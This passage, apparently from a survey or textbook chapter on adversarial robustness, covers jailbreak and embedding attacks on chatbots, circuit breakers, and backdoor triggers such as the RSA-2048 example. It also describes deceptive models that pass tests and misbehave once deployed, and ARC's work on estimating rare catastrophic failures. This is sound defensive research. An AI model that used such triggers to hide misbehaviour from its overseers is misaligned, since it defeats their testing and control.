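Hu and colleagues argue that a better search around each training request would not solve the problem. Models trained on a fixed set of requests can resist a complex optimised attack and still comply when someone translates or rewords the request. Such prompts are ordinary language that the training data did not cover. They often work on several models, whereas optimised prompts tend to exploit weaknesses of one model.

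Their method therefore uses a second language model to generate many prompts that could naturally lead to a given harmful answer. For each type of harmful behaviour, the method keeps the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts and runs the embedding search around each one. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods achieved. However, like MixAT, the method no longer avoids producing harmful prompts.

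They also prove that the average worst-case loss over generated prompts differs from that over real ones by at most 2Mτ, where M is the largest possible loss and τ is the average total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts for a given harmful answer. If losses range from 0 to M and τ is 0.5, the bound is uninformative, because two average losses can't differ by more than M anyway. Nobody knows τ for real language, so the result supports the approach but doesn't guarantee that it works.

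Errors in scoring affect all of these comparisons, because another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Many tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would give an attack with 100 independent attempts a success rate of 63%, even if every answer was harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, in one comparison, the attack that had seemed strongest had the lowest success rate after correction for such errors. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the answers their judge counted as successful attacks might be harmless.

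### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers change the activations that go with harmful answers without searching for a perturbation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer, so it may be easier to block the answer than to find the prompts. They run the original model and the model in training on the same harmful text and compare their activations, r and r′:

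$$L_{harmful}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{r\cdot r'}{\|r\|\,\|r'\|}\right)$$

This loss is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If r is (3, 4), for example, the loss is 0.96 for r′ = (4, 3) and 0 for r′ = (4, −3). When the vectors are at right angles, the activations should no longer help the model continue the harmful answer, and the model's output often becomes incoherent. A second loss, ‖r − r′‖, keeps the activations for harmless text close to the originals. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

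Zou and colleagues tested two chatbots under nine attacks and with no attack. The average success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B, with almost no change in conversation scores. R2D2's average was 31.7%. The harmless training text included XSTest, so we can't use that test to tell whether these models refuse too much.

One of the nine attacks changed the embeddings directly and succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) strengthened this attack, which then succeeded every time on both models.

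The attack also succeeded every time on Llama 2 and two other ordinary chatbots, so its success doesn't show that circuit breakers are weaker than other defences. It had no limit on the size of its changes, and Jermyn's example of the forbidden word shows that an adversary without limits can produce almost any output. Schwinn and Geisler therefore recommend treating high robustness against unlimited vector attacks as a warning that the test was too weak. Anyone who downloads an open model can set its embeddings, but users of a chatbot on a company's website can't.

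## Reducing failures whose inputs nobody can write down

Jermyn's cryptographic trigger, described above, resembles an earlier example in which a model behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, and nobody has found its two prime factors. The model can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce them. The model could therefore pass every test during training and start to misbehave once someone publishes the factors.

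Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses Paul Christiano's example of a model that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number known to be composite but not yet factored. Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy would work the same way. The trigger could be a date after training ends, or something that may not exist at all.

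Passing many ordinary tests is weak evidence of safety even if a model fails at random. Suppose the model has the same unknown chance of failing on each input, and every value of that chance is equally likely before testing. After n tests without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). After a million such tests, the chance of a failure is about 1% in the next 10,000 uses and about 50% in the next million. This calculation also assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, which would stop being true once the factors were public.

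### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Christiano's solution was to let the adversary offer a pseudo-input, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", which describes a class of inputs without giving any of them. An overseer then judges how the model would behave in that situation. Christiano set two conditions for this to work:

- It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
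- If the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

"Unacceptable" has a narrow meaning here. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything useful.

The first condition rules out descriptions that presuppose the failure. No model can behave well on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", because the description already says that it doesn't. Hubinger avoids having to ban such descriptions by also asking how likely the situation is. If α is a pseudo-input, the penalty is

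$$\max_\alpha\;P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha)$$

where P(α) is the chance that an input met in use fits the description. For example:

| Pseudo-input | Chance that it arises | Chance of unacceptable behaviour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 1 in a million | 90% | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The user asks for medical advice | 5% | 1 in a million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

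For a model that never behaves unacceptably, "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably" has probability zero, so the penalty is zero too.

The adversary's job is to draw the overseer's attention to cases, such as RSA-2048, that the overseer might never think of when asked about inputs in general. A perfect overseer would not need this help. It could be given the description "any input", which has probability 1, so the product would be the model's total chance of unacceptable behaviour.

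### What the overseer would have to know

The penalty depends on the overseer's risk estimates, which Hubinger says would have to meet several conditions. When the overseer thinks the risk is low, it must really be low. For this, the overseer needs a good model of the inputs the system will meet in use, and of how the system will behave in situations that nobody can create for a test. If the system is dangerous, there must be a pseudo-input that would convince the overseer that it is, and the adversary must be able to find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.

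The overseer in this proposal is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult it. If the model has started to deceive people, its overseer may be unreliable too. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that developers still trust, and retraining from just before the problem appeared. This works only if the overseer catches the problem before the model learns to deceive it.

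Hubinger considers the most critical condition to be that training can find a capable model that the overseer can confidently judge to be safe. An overseer that is uncertain by default will rarely approve a dangerous model, but it will not approve a safe one either unless it can understand how that model works. He concludes that the approach is unlikely to work without much better tools for looking inside models.

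### Calculating a probability that sampling cannot show

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to replace the overseer's judgement with a calculation. Let D be a distribution of inputs, M the model, and C a detector that gives 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other. The aim is to estimate

$$P_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

without finding an input on which the model fails, and then to train the model to lower the estimate. ARC expects such estimates to be one form of relaxed adversarial training.

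For example, suppose the detector gives each action a danger score, and the scores over all inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a score above 6 counts as a failure, the probability of failure is about 1 in a billion. A million samples would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a failure. Even if they contained one, the yes-or-no result would have no gradient.

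The formula for the probability of failure, 1 − Φ(6 − μ), does have a gradient. Here μ is the mean score and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Lowering μ by 0.1 nearly halves the probability, and lowering it by 1 cuts the probability to about 1.3 in a trillion. Training would use the logarithm of the probability, because the gradient of the probability is only about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

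To get the distribution of the score, ARC starts with a distribution of inputs and works out what each layer does to it. The simplest version assumes that the activations at every layer follow a multivariate normal distribution, which a mean for each neuron and a covariance for each pair of neurons describe completely. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the inputs.
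2. At a linear layer with weights W and constants c, replace them with Wμ + c and WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At a ReLU layer, calculate the mean and covariance of the outputs, then treat the outputs as normal even though they are not.
4. Repeat to the last layer and calculate the probability that the score crosses the failure threshold.

The two-input network used earlier to explain interval bounds has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and a margin of h₂ − 2h₁. In this example, its inputs vary independently around (1, 1), each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

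| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.141 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | 0.141 |
| h₁ | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0.141 |
| Margin | 0.887 | 0.217 |

The mean margin is 4.08 standard deviations above zero, so the estimated chance of an error is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. The true chance is 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 35 times higher. The estimate is too low because h₁ is zero half the time and occasionally large, while a normal distribution is symmetric about its mean. The mean and covariance are exactly right here, but they don't determine how often extreme values occur.

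ARC would also let a red team (people who look for failures) choose a whole distribution of inputs. The red team would adjust its mean and covariance to make failure as likely as possible, and developers would then train the model to make failure less likely.

ARC's second method describes activations as sums of independent features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. The method calculates its training loss instead of estimating it from samples, so it could in principle learn features that appear only on catastrophic inputs. However, the usual loss mostly favours features that describe ordinary behaviour, so the method could miss a "lethality" feature that is vital for estimating the risk but almost useless for anything else. ARC has not yet found a loss that solves this problem.

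### Two flaws in modelling one layer at a time

ARC considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. The first is that it discards information about how the network computed each activation. Suppose the first layer calculates h(x), a complicated function that is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network outputs 1 with probability 100%. But a layer-by-layer estimate treats the two results as independent coin tosses and gives 50%. A better method would have to model all the layers together and detect the repeated calculation.

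The second flaw concerns combinations of activations that no input can produce. If the estimate allows them, a network that checks its own activations for consistency will seem to fail checks it always passes. If the estimate excludes them, it is exact for some distribution of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if a real failing input exists. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of N inputs causes a failure and a 50% chance that none does. A reasonable estimate of the failure probability is 1/(2N), but a method that excludes impossible combinations would usually have to give zero. ARC therefore suggests tracking summary statistics that need not come from any actual distribution.

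### Four estimators on small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token, out of 48,262, as the most likely next token. They used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish text and fragments of Python code. Each token in an input was drawn independently, so the inputs looked like "is invent School not found from" rather than real sentences.

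For each model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probability of each output token. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimator could use only as much compute as 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once.

| Estimator | How it works | Looks for inputs that cause the event |
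|---|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) | Uses gradients to make helpful tokens more common at each position | Yes |
| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) | Changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the target | Yes |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) | Splits the final activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs | No |
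| Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) | Fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | No |

If 10% of the samples in importance sampling show the event, and each of those inputs is 100 million times as likely to be drawn as under the original distribution, correcting for the oversampling gives an estimated probability of 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in a billion.

QLD can estimate the probability of an event that never occurs in its sample. Suppose the model produces the target only when both parts of the activation are unusually large, each of which happens on 1 input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about six or seven with a large first part and as many with a large second part, but probably none with both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 of which produce the target. The estimate is then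 1 in 100 million, which is correct if the two parts are independent.

Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD. GLD did barely better than giving every token the same probability. ITGIS did best on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

### Why the ranking is less certain

The error measure in this comparison penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, one ten times too high has an error of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. Because several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

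Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know these true probabilities in a real application. They repeated the tests without the adjustment, using a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens. QLD avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

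They also introduced GA-AMLS, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. If the target's score must pass nine thresholds, and a tenth of the cases that reach each threshold pass it, the overall probability is 1 in a billion. The method repeatedly discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies. It takes more computation than QLD. It also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so it may produce activations that no text can cause.

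When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS was the most accurate method on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because its estimates were too high. The best method therefore depends on whether a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. The "true" values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

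### Why extrapolation still matters for training

Besides accuracy, the choice of estimator should depend on whether training on it requires inputs that cause the failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate means finding such inputs and training on them. This is essentially explicit adversarial training, and it cannot deal with the RSA-2048 example. Training on an activation-based estimate does not need these inputs, and in this respect it resembles latent adversarial training.

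We can sometimes estimate how likely an output is even when we can't find an input that produces it. For example, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit string that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular string is computationally infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, the probability of getting that string is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Wu and Hilton did not train any models to lower their estimates. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) trained networks with this kind of estimate, but to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. The experiments used small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, on a simple algorithmic task.

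Like the error count discussed earlier, accuracy on a fixed set of examples is flat, but accuracy over a whole distribution changes smoothly. Suppose a model has to classify a number z as positive or negative, and it answers "positive" whenever z is above w. If z follows a standard normal distribution, accuracy over that distribution is 80.9% at w = 0.5 and rises steadily as w moves towards 0.

Wu estimated this overall accuracy by tracking distributions through the network. Training on the estimate often gave better accuracy than training on cross-entropy. Wu calls this the first compelling case in which such an estimator beat standard machine-learning methods. The result shows that training on an activation-based estimate can work, but not that such training makes rare failures less frequent.

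### ARC's results for wide random networks

A more recent ARC paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), improves on the normal approximation by tracking cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first two orders are the means and covariances. The third measures skewness, and all orders from the third upwards are zero for a normal distribution.

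In the two-input network above, most of the estimate's error came from the skewness of h₁. Adding a standard correction for the margin's third cumulant raises the estimated chance of an error from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is about four times too low instead of 35 times. However, the computation grows quickly at higher orders. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 entries in its table of covariances and almost 17 million in its table of third-order cumulants. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reduce the computation by storing the largest tables in compressed form.

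In tests on simple networks with four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, random weights and normally distributed inputs, the method estimated the average output more accurately than sampling did with the same amount of computation. This held over computation budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases the method's error was over 100 times smaller. Its advantage in estimating tail probabilities grew as the events became rarer.

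For a given depth and a small enough target error, the method provably needs less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, and the method handles depth less well than width.

The estimates are differentiable, so they can also be used for training. In a small demonstration, one network learned to imitate a random network of a different width without any sampled inputs. The paper suggests that this approach could eventually make catastrophic failures much rarer. Trained models are a harder case than random ones, however, because training can create structure that makes the approximations fail, such as a check for the factors of RSA-2048.

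### Training a model so that its failures are predictable

Another way to estimate rare failures is to extrapolate from the worst results in a test. If 1 task in 100 has a risk score above 2 and 1 in 1,000 has a score above 3, a straight-line forecast is that 1 in 10,000 will score above 4. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) train the model so that these forecasts are more accurate. They describe their work as the training-time complement to ARC's research.

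The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the actual scores in a larger set of tasks. Training on this loss alone can make the model worse. In one illustration, a language model had to keep a password secret, and training made the forecast accurate but also made the model more likely to reveal the password. Before training, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to a 35% chance of a leak, while the actual chance was 93%. After training, the forecast was 97.8% and the actual chance was 98.3%.

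Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any part of an update that would raise a task's risk. The main password experiment used a 600-million-parameter model and included rare attacks that small tests usually missed. The chance of a leak on the worst prompt fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, both with this method and with direct training to reduce leaks. But this method changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much as direct training did, and the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60.

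Another test used an agent that had to avoid traps on a small grid. Its largest loss of reward relative to the best possible route fell by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 after direct training. The forecasts improved about as much as with direct training, although a simple correction afterwards made them clearly better.

This method doesn't solve the RSA-2048 problem, because the training data for the password game included adversarial prompts found by GCG, the discrete search described earlier. A model can learn to resist a kind of attack that is rare in its training data, but that is no reason to expect it to resist a kind that the data doesn't include.

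Harmful answers can also be rare when the prompt is known, because a language model chooses its words at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They create unsafe versions of the model that give harmful answers more often, sample from those, and correct for the difference. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful answer. Someone still has to supply the prompt, so this method measures a different risk than ARC's does.

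### Recognising a catastrophe

ARC's estimates are only as good as the detector C, and nobody yet knows how to build a reliable one. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker but trusted AI system examine what the stronger one proposes. The weaker system could take more time, question the stronger one, run experiments and reject anything it didn't understand.

This detector can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If it recognised only 1 in 1,000, the estimate would be 1,000 times too low, but it could still be far higher for a dangerous model than for a safe one. ARC argues that safe models almost never take catastrophic actions by accident, because such actions are complicated, whereas a deceptive model will sometimes choose one because it mistakes training for deployment. The detector fails completely if it can never recognise some catastrophes and the model can tell which ones.

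False alarms are also a problem, because harmless actions may fool the detector the way adversarial images fool a classifier. If a safe model triggers a false alarm on 1 input in a million and a deceptive model acts harmfully on 1 in a billion, the estimates for the two will be almost the same.

ARC hopes to distinguish actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions a model chose because they look harmless. It has not prioritized detectors because it thinks the estimation methods are more likely to fail than the search for a useful definition of catastrophe.

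### Choosing the distribution

A failure that is very unlikely on one distribution of inputs can be much more likely on another. For example, a model might fail only when its input contains a factor of RSA-2048. If each factor has 1,024 binary digits, a random string of that length matches one of them with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Once the factors were published, they might appear in one document in a million. Training the model to lower its average risk on random strings would do almost nothing to remove this trigger.

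ARC suggests adding noise to the training data so that the distribution includes more unusual inputs. A red team could also use other AI systems to generate realistic inputs, and ARC would estimate how likely this process is to produce a failure, even if it never does so in practice. Neither solution is complete, because if a deceptive model knows about a future opportunity that its developers don't, their distribution may leave it out. ARC proposes that the estimate should use everything the model knows about the inputs it will meet. This would require extracting that knowledge, which is another unsolved problem that ARC works on.

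### Errors that training can exploit

An estimator that works well on existing models can become misleading when developers train against it. Suppose a danger score follows a standard normal distribution as before, except that a hidden switch adds 10 to it on one input in a million. The switch hardly affects the mean or the standard deviation, so the normal approximation still gives a chance of about 1 in a billion that the score exceeds 6, while the true chance is about 1 in a million. Training that lowers the mean by 1 makes the estimate about 770 times smaller but leaves the true chance almost unchanged.

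Calculating such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard in general, so perfect estimates are unrealistic. ARC replies that an estimate only has to be good enough to reveal a model that misbehaves deliberately. Its example is a logical formula with many clauses, each ruling out one of the eight possible combinations of three true-or-false variables. If the formula has 100 random clauses, a random assignment satisfies all of them with an average probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This is a sensible estimate for a randomly chosen formula, even though checking whether the formula has any solution may be infeasible.

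The estimate could be badly wrong if someone chose the formula because it had many solutions, and training chooses a network's weights in a similar way. ARC therefore wants to start with an estimate for a random network and update it throughout training, using the same information that shapes the model. ARC hopes the estimate would then account for any switch that training created, but it has not yet demonstrated this on a trained language model.

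## Testing whether the training worked

A low relaxed loss is not by itself evidence that the model is robust, because training lowers the loss in whatever way is easiest, which may mean exploiting something the loss leaves out. For example, a gradient penalty ignores curvature, a search over embeddings can miss the worst vector, and an estimated probability of failure can miss a hidden trigger.

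A valid upper bound on the adversarial loss can certify robustness, but only for the inputs on which someone has computed it. With two classes, an input has a certificate exactly when the cross-entropy loss at its lowest possible margin is below log 2, or about 0.693. The average over many inputs is less informative. If the bound is 0.1 for 90% of inputs and 3.1 for the rest, the average is only 0.4, but a tenth of the inputs have no certificate.

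Explicit attacks are useful for testing the finished model. A search for adversarial examples that is too slow to repeat at every training update may be practical to run once, after training. This search should differ from any used in training, because a model can learn to resist one kind of attack and still fail under another.

### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

The basic test measures clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy on the same inputs, using the same perturbation set for the attacks and the certification. These inputs must not have been used for training or for choosing the settings. The attacks should be the strongest available, and if there are several, an input counts towards accuracy under attack only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

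Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 inputs right when they are clean, 780 survive attack and 650 have certificates.

| Result | Inputs | Is the model robust there? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any change | 80 | No |
| Right when clean, wrong under attack | 140 | No |
| Survives every attack, but has no proof | 130 | Unknown |
| Certified | 650 | Yes |

The true robust accuracy on these inputs lies between 65% and 78%. If an attack succeeds on a certified input, either the code has a mistake or the attack and the verifier are using different perturbation sets.

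A wide gap between the last two numbers means that the attack is weak, the bounds are loose, or both. In the earlier experiment with typing errors in film reviews, the attack was weak. For image networks trained only on attacks, loose bounds cause much of the gap. Stronger attacks lower the top of the range, and better verifiers raise the bottom.

Nobody can yet certify a chatbot against jailbreaks, so the certified lower bound on its robust accuracy is zero. The test of its clean accuracy should include harmless requests that look harmful, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

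### How complete verifiers narrow the range

A complete verifier keeps dividing a question into cases until it has proved each one or found a real failure. Consider again the network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but with a margin of h₂ − h₁. At x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, a linear relaxation gives a lowest margin of 0.7, while the true value is 0.8. A complete verifier can split the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

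- If x₁ − x₂ is negative or zero, h₁ is 0 and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at least 0.8.
- If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the margin is 2x₂ − 1, which is also at least 0.8.

Neither case needs an approximation, so the result is exact. In larger networks, the verifier can stop dividing a case as soon as a bound settles it, so it does not have to check every combination of signs.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines this splitting with linear relaxations. The α part tightens the bound by adjusting the straight lines around each neuron with gradient ascent, and the β part adds each case's restrictions to the calculation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first in the latest annual competition for such tools, with 2,344.0 points in the main track, just ahead of Vibecheck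 with 2,278.6.

Verification is still a bottleneck, even for networks trained to make it easy. One of the competition's new benchmarks uses image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which minimizes a weighted average of an attack loss and an interval bound. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column below adds the undecided images to the certified ones.

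| Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| The same, with wider layers | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |

At ε = 2/255, the wider network has lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust. At ε = 8/255, the range is narrow, so low certified accuracy mostly reflects real failures rather than the verifier's limits.

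The competition also included a text benchmark, built by rewording sentences in many ways, converting them into vectors of 30 numbers, and drawing the smallest box around all versions of each sentence. It used two small classifiers trained on attacks inside such boxes. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. The two leading verifiers settled all 1,080 test cases, proving 418 boxes safe and finding a failure in the other 662. Training on attacks had left failures in 61% of the boxes tested, although a failing point in a box need not correspond to any sentence.

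Verifiers can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Some errors are hard to notice. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool reported more than 123. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark is unlikely to expose false proofs because its designers had removed most of the cases with known adversarial examples. Running a second verifier on important results is a sensible precaution. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

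### Gradient masking

Accuracy under attack can also be misleadingly high because of gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the failures.

For example, suppose a classifier rounds its input x to the nearest 0.1 and then computes a margin of 0.5 − 2x. At x = 0.2 the margin is 0.1, so the classifier is correct. An attacker who may change x by up to 0.1 can cause an error, because x = 0.3 gives a margin of −0.1. But small changes to x = 0.2 don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack stays at 0.2. Random guesses would find the error easily, since a quarter of the allowed inputs round to 0.3.

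Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without certificates from one leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that the original papers had set. They used a different technique for each way of spoiling the gradient:

- If a step has no useful gradient, the attack runs the network normally but replaces that step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. In the rounding example, treating the rounded value as x gives a slope of −2, and the attack moves straight to 0.3.
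- If the defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- If a long chain of calculations makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attack searches over a different set of variables that avoids the chain.

They also listed five signs that something is wrong with an attack:

- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attack that cannot see the network's gradients succeeds more often than one that can.
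- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some inputs. It should always succeed, since it could replace the whole image.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing much larger changes hardly increases the attack's success.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training showed none of these signs, but their absence doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

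Masking and real robustness can also occur together. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that a network probably has some of each if its accuracy is high under gradient attacks and fair under attacks that don't use its gradients.

### Image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed circuit breakers) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a class, partly at random, and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under a 250-step gradient attack that could change the image by a total length of 7, compared with 5.0% after ordinary training.

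Their other tests explain this difference. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four versions of the same network. The "Transferred" row shows each network's lowest accuracy against images made to fool another of the four. The direct-attack scores in the first row come from the transfer experiment and differ slightly from those above.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Ordinary, with adversarial examples | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, with adversarial examples |
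|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, total length 7 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| Transferred, total length 7 | 7.2 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 22.6 |
| Direct, each value by 8/255 | 13.4 | 25.1 | 15.8 | 38.5 |
| Direct, each value by 16/255 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 11.6 | 19.6 | 12.0 | 32.4 |

The evidence suggests that training with reinforcement learning alone leads to masking. Adversarial images made for another network reduce the trained network's accuracy from 48.8% to 7.9%. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches, it does no better than the ordinary network. Raising the limit on the size of changes from 1 to 7 also reduces its accuracy surprisingly little, from 70.1% to 55.8%.

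Comparing the two ways of limiting the change gives further evidence that the direct attack overestimated the network's accuracy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 16/255 gives a change of length about 3.5. An attacker allowed a length of 7 can therefore make all of these changes and many more. If the tests used the same network and images, the network's true accuracy at length 7 is at most 4.2%, and the direct attack overestimated it by more than 50 percentage points.

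Zou and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning alone does not remove the failures. Their measurements show that the attack works poorly because the gradients are small and successive steps often point in conflicting directions. They regard this as a useful first layer of defence, to combine with adversarial training. It may stop someone who runs only a standard attack, but anyone who can train an ordinary network on the same data can get around it.

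The combination does seem to be more robust than ordinary adversarial training, since it also does better under transferred attacks and Square Attack. But its accuracy falls by more than half under the transferred attacks, so part of its apparent robustness is masking as well. Zou and colleagues report no certified accuracy and did not design an attack specifically for their method, both of which would help to separate real robustness from masking. It is also unclear how much of the real gain comes from reinforcement learning, because the networks that used it trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 100.

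### Worst-case reward for agents

For an agent, the equivalent of accuracy under attack is the total reward under attack, and gradient attacks can be even less reliable here. They usually try to change the agent's next action, whether or not the change does any harm. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, the attack sometimes left the reward unchanged or even raised it slightly. The paper takes this as a sign that the attack is weak, and proposes Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a test for agents with a fixed list of actions:

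1. Compute a lower and an upper limit for every action's Q-value within the perturbation set.
2. List the actions whose upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit. An attacker might be able to cause any of these.
3. Take the listed action with the lowest Q-value on the undisturbed observation, and add the reward it earns.
4. Repeat until the episode ends.

This needs only one run through the episode. Absolute Worst-Case Reward instead tries every sequence of listed actions and returns the lowest total reward. If the agent and its environment are deterministic, no attack within the perturbation set can reduce the total reward below this value from the same starting point. But with two listed actions at each of 80 steps, there are about 10²⁴ sequences to try.

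The greedy value can be higher than the lowest reward an attacker can cause, because Q-values don't account for later interference. In the earlier example of two paths, the Q-value at the fork is 9 for the narrow path and 7.2 for the wide one. If an attacker can cause either choice, the greedy test follows the wide path because its Q-value is lower, and the worst action there still earns 7 points. The absolute test also checks the narrow path, where the attacker can cause a loss of 10 points.

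The greedy value can never be below the absolute one, because the greedy test follows one of the sequences that the absolute test checks. It can still overstate the harm real attacks can do, because loose bounds may put actions on the list that no disturbance can cause.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two tests on the first 80 frames of the Atari game Freeway, checking whether the agent would earn its first point. The results matched perfectly for three sizes of disturbance. For two others, they matched in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy test was too optimistic in the other three. This is encouraging, but a short stretch of one game is weak evidence about long episodes in which early mistakes matter later.

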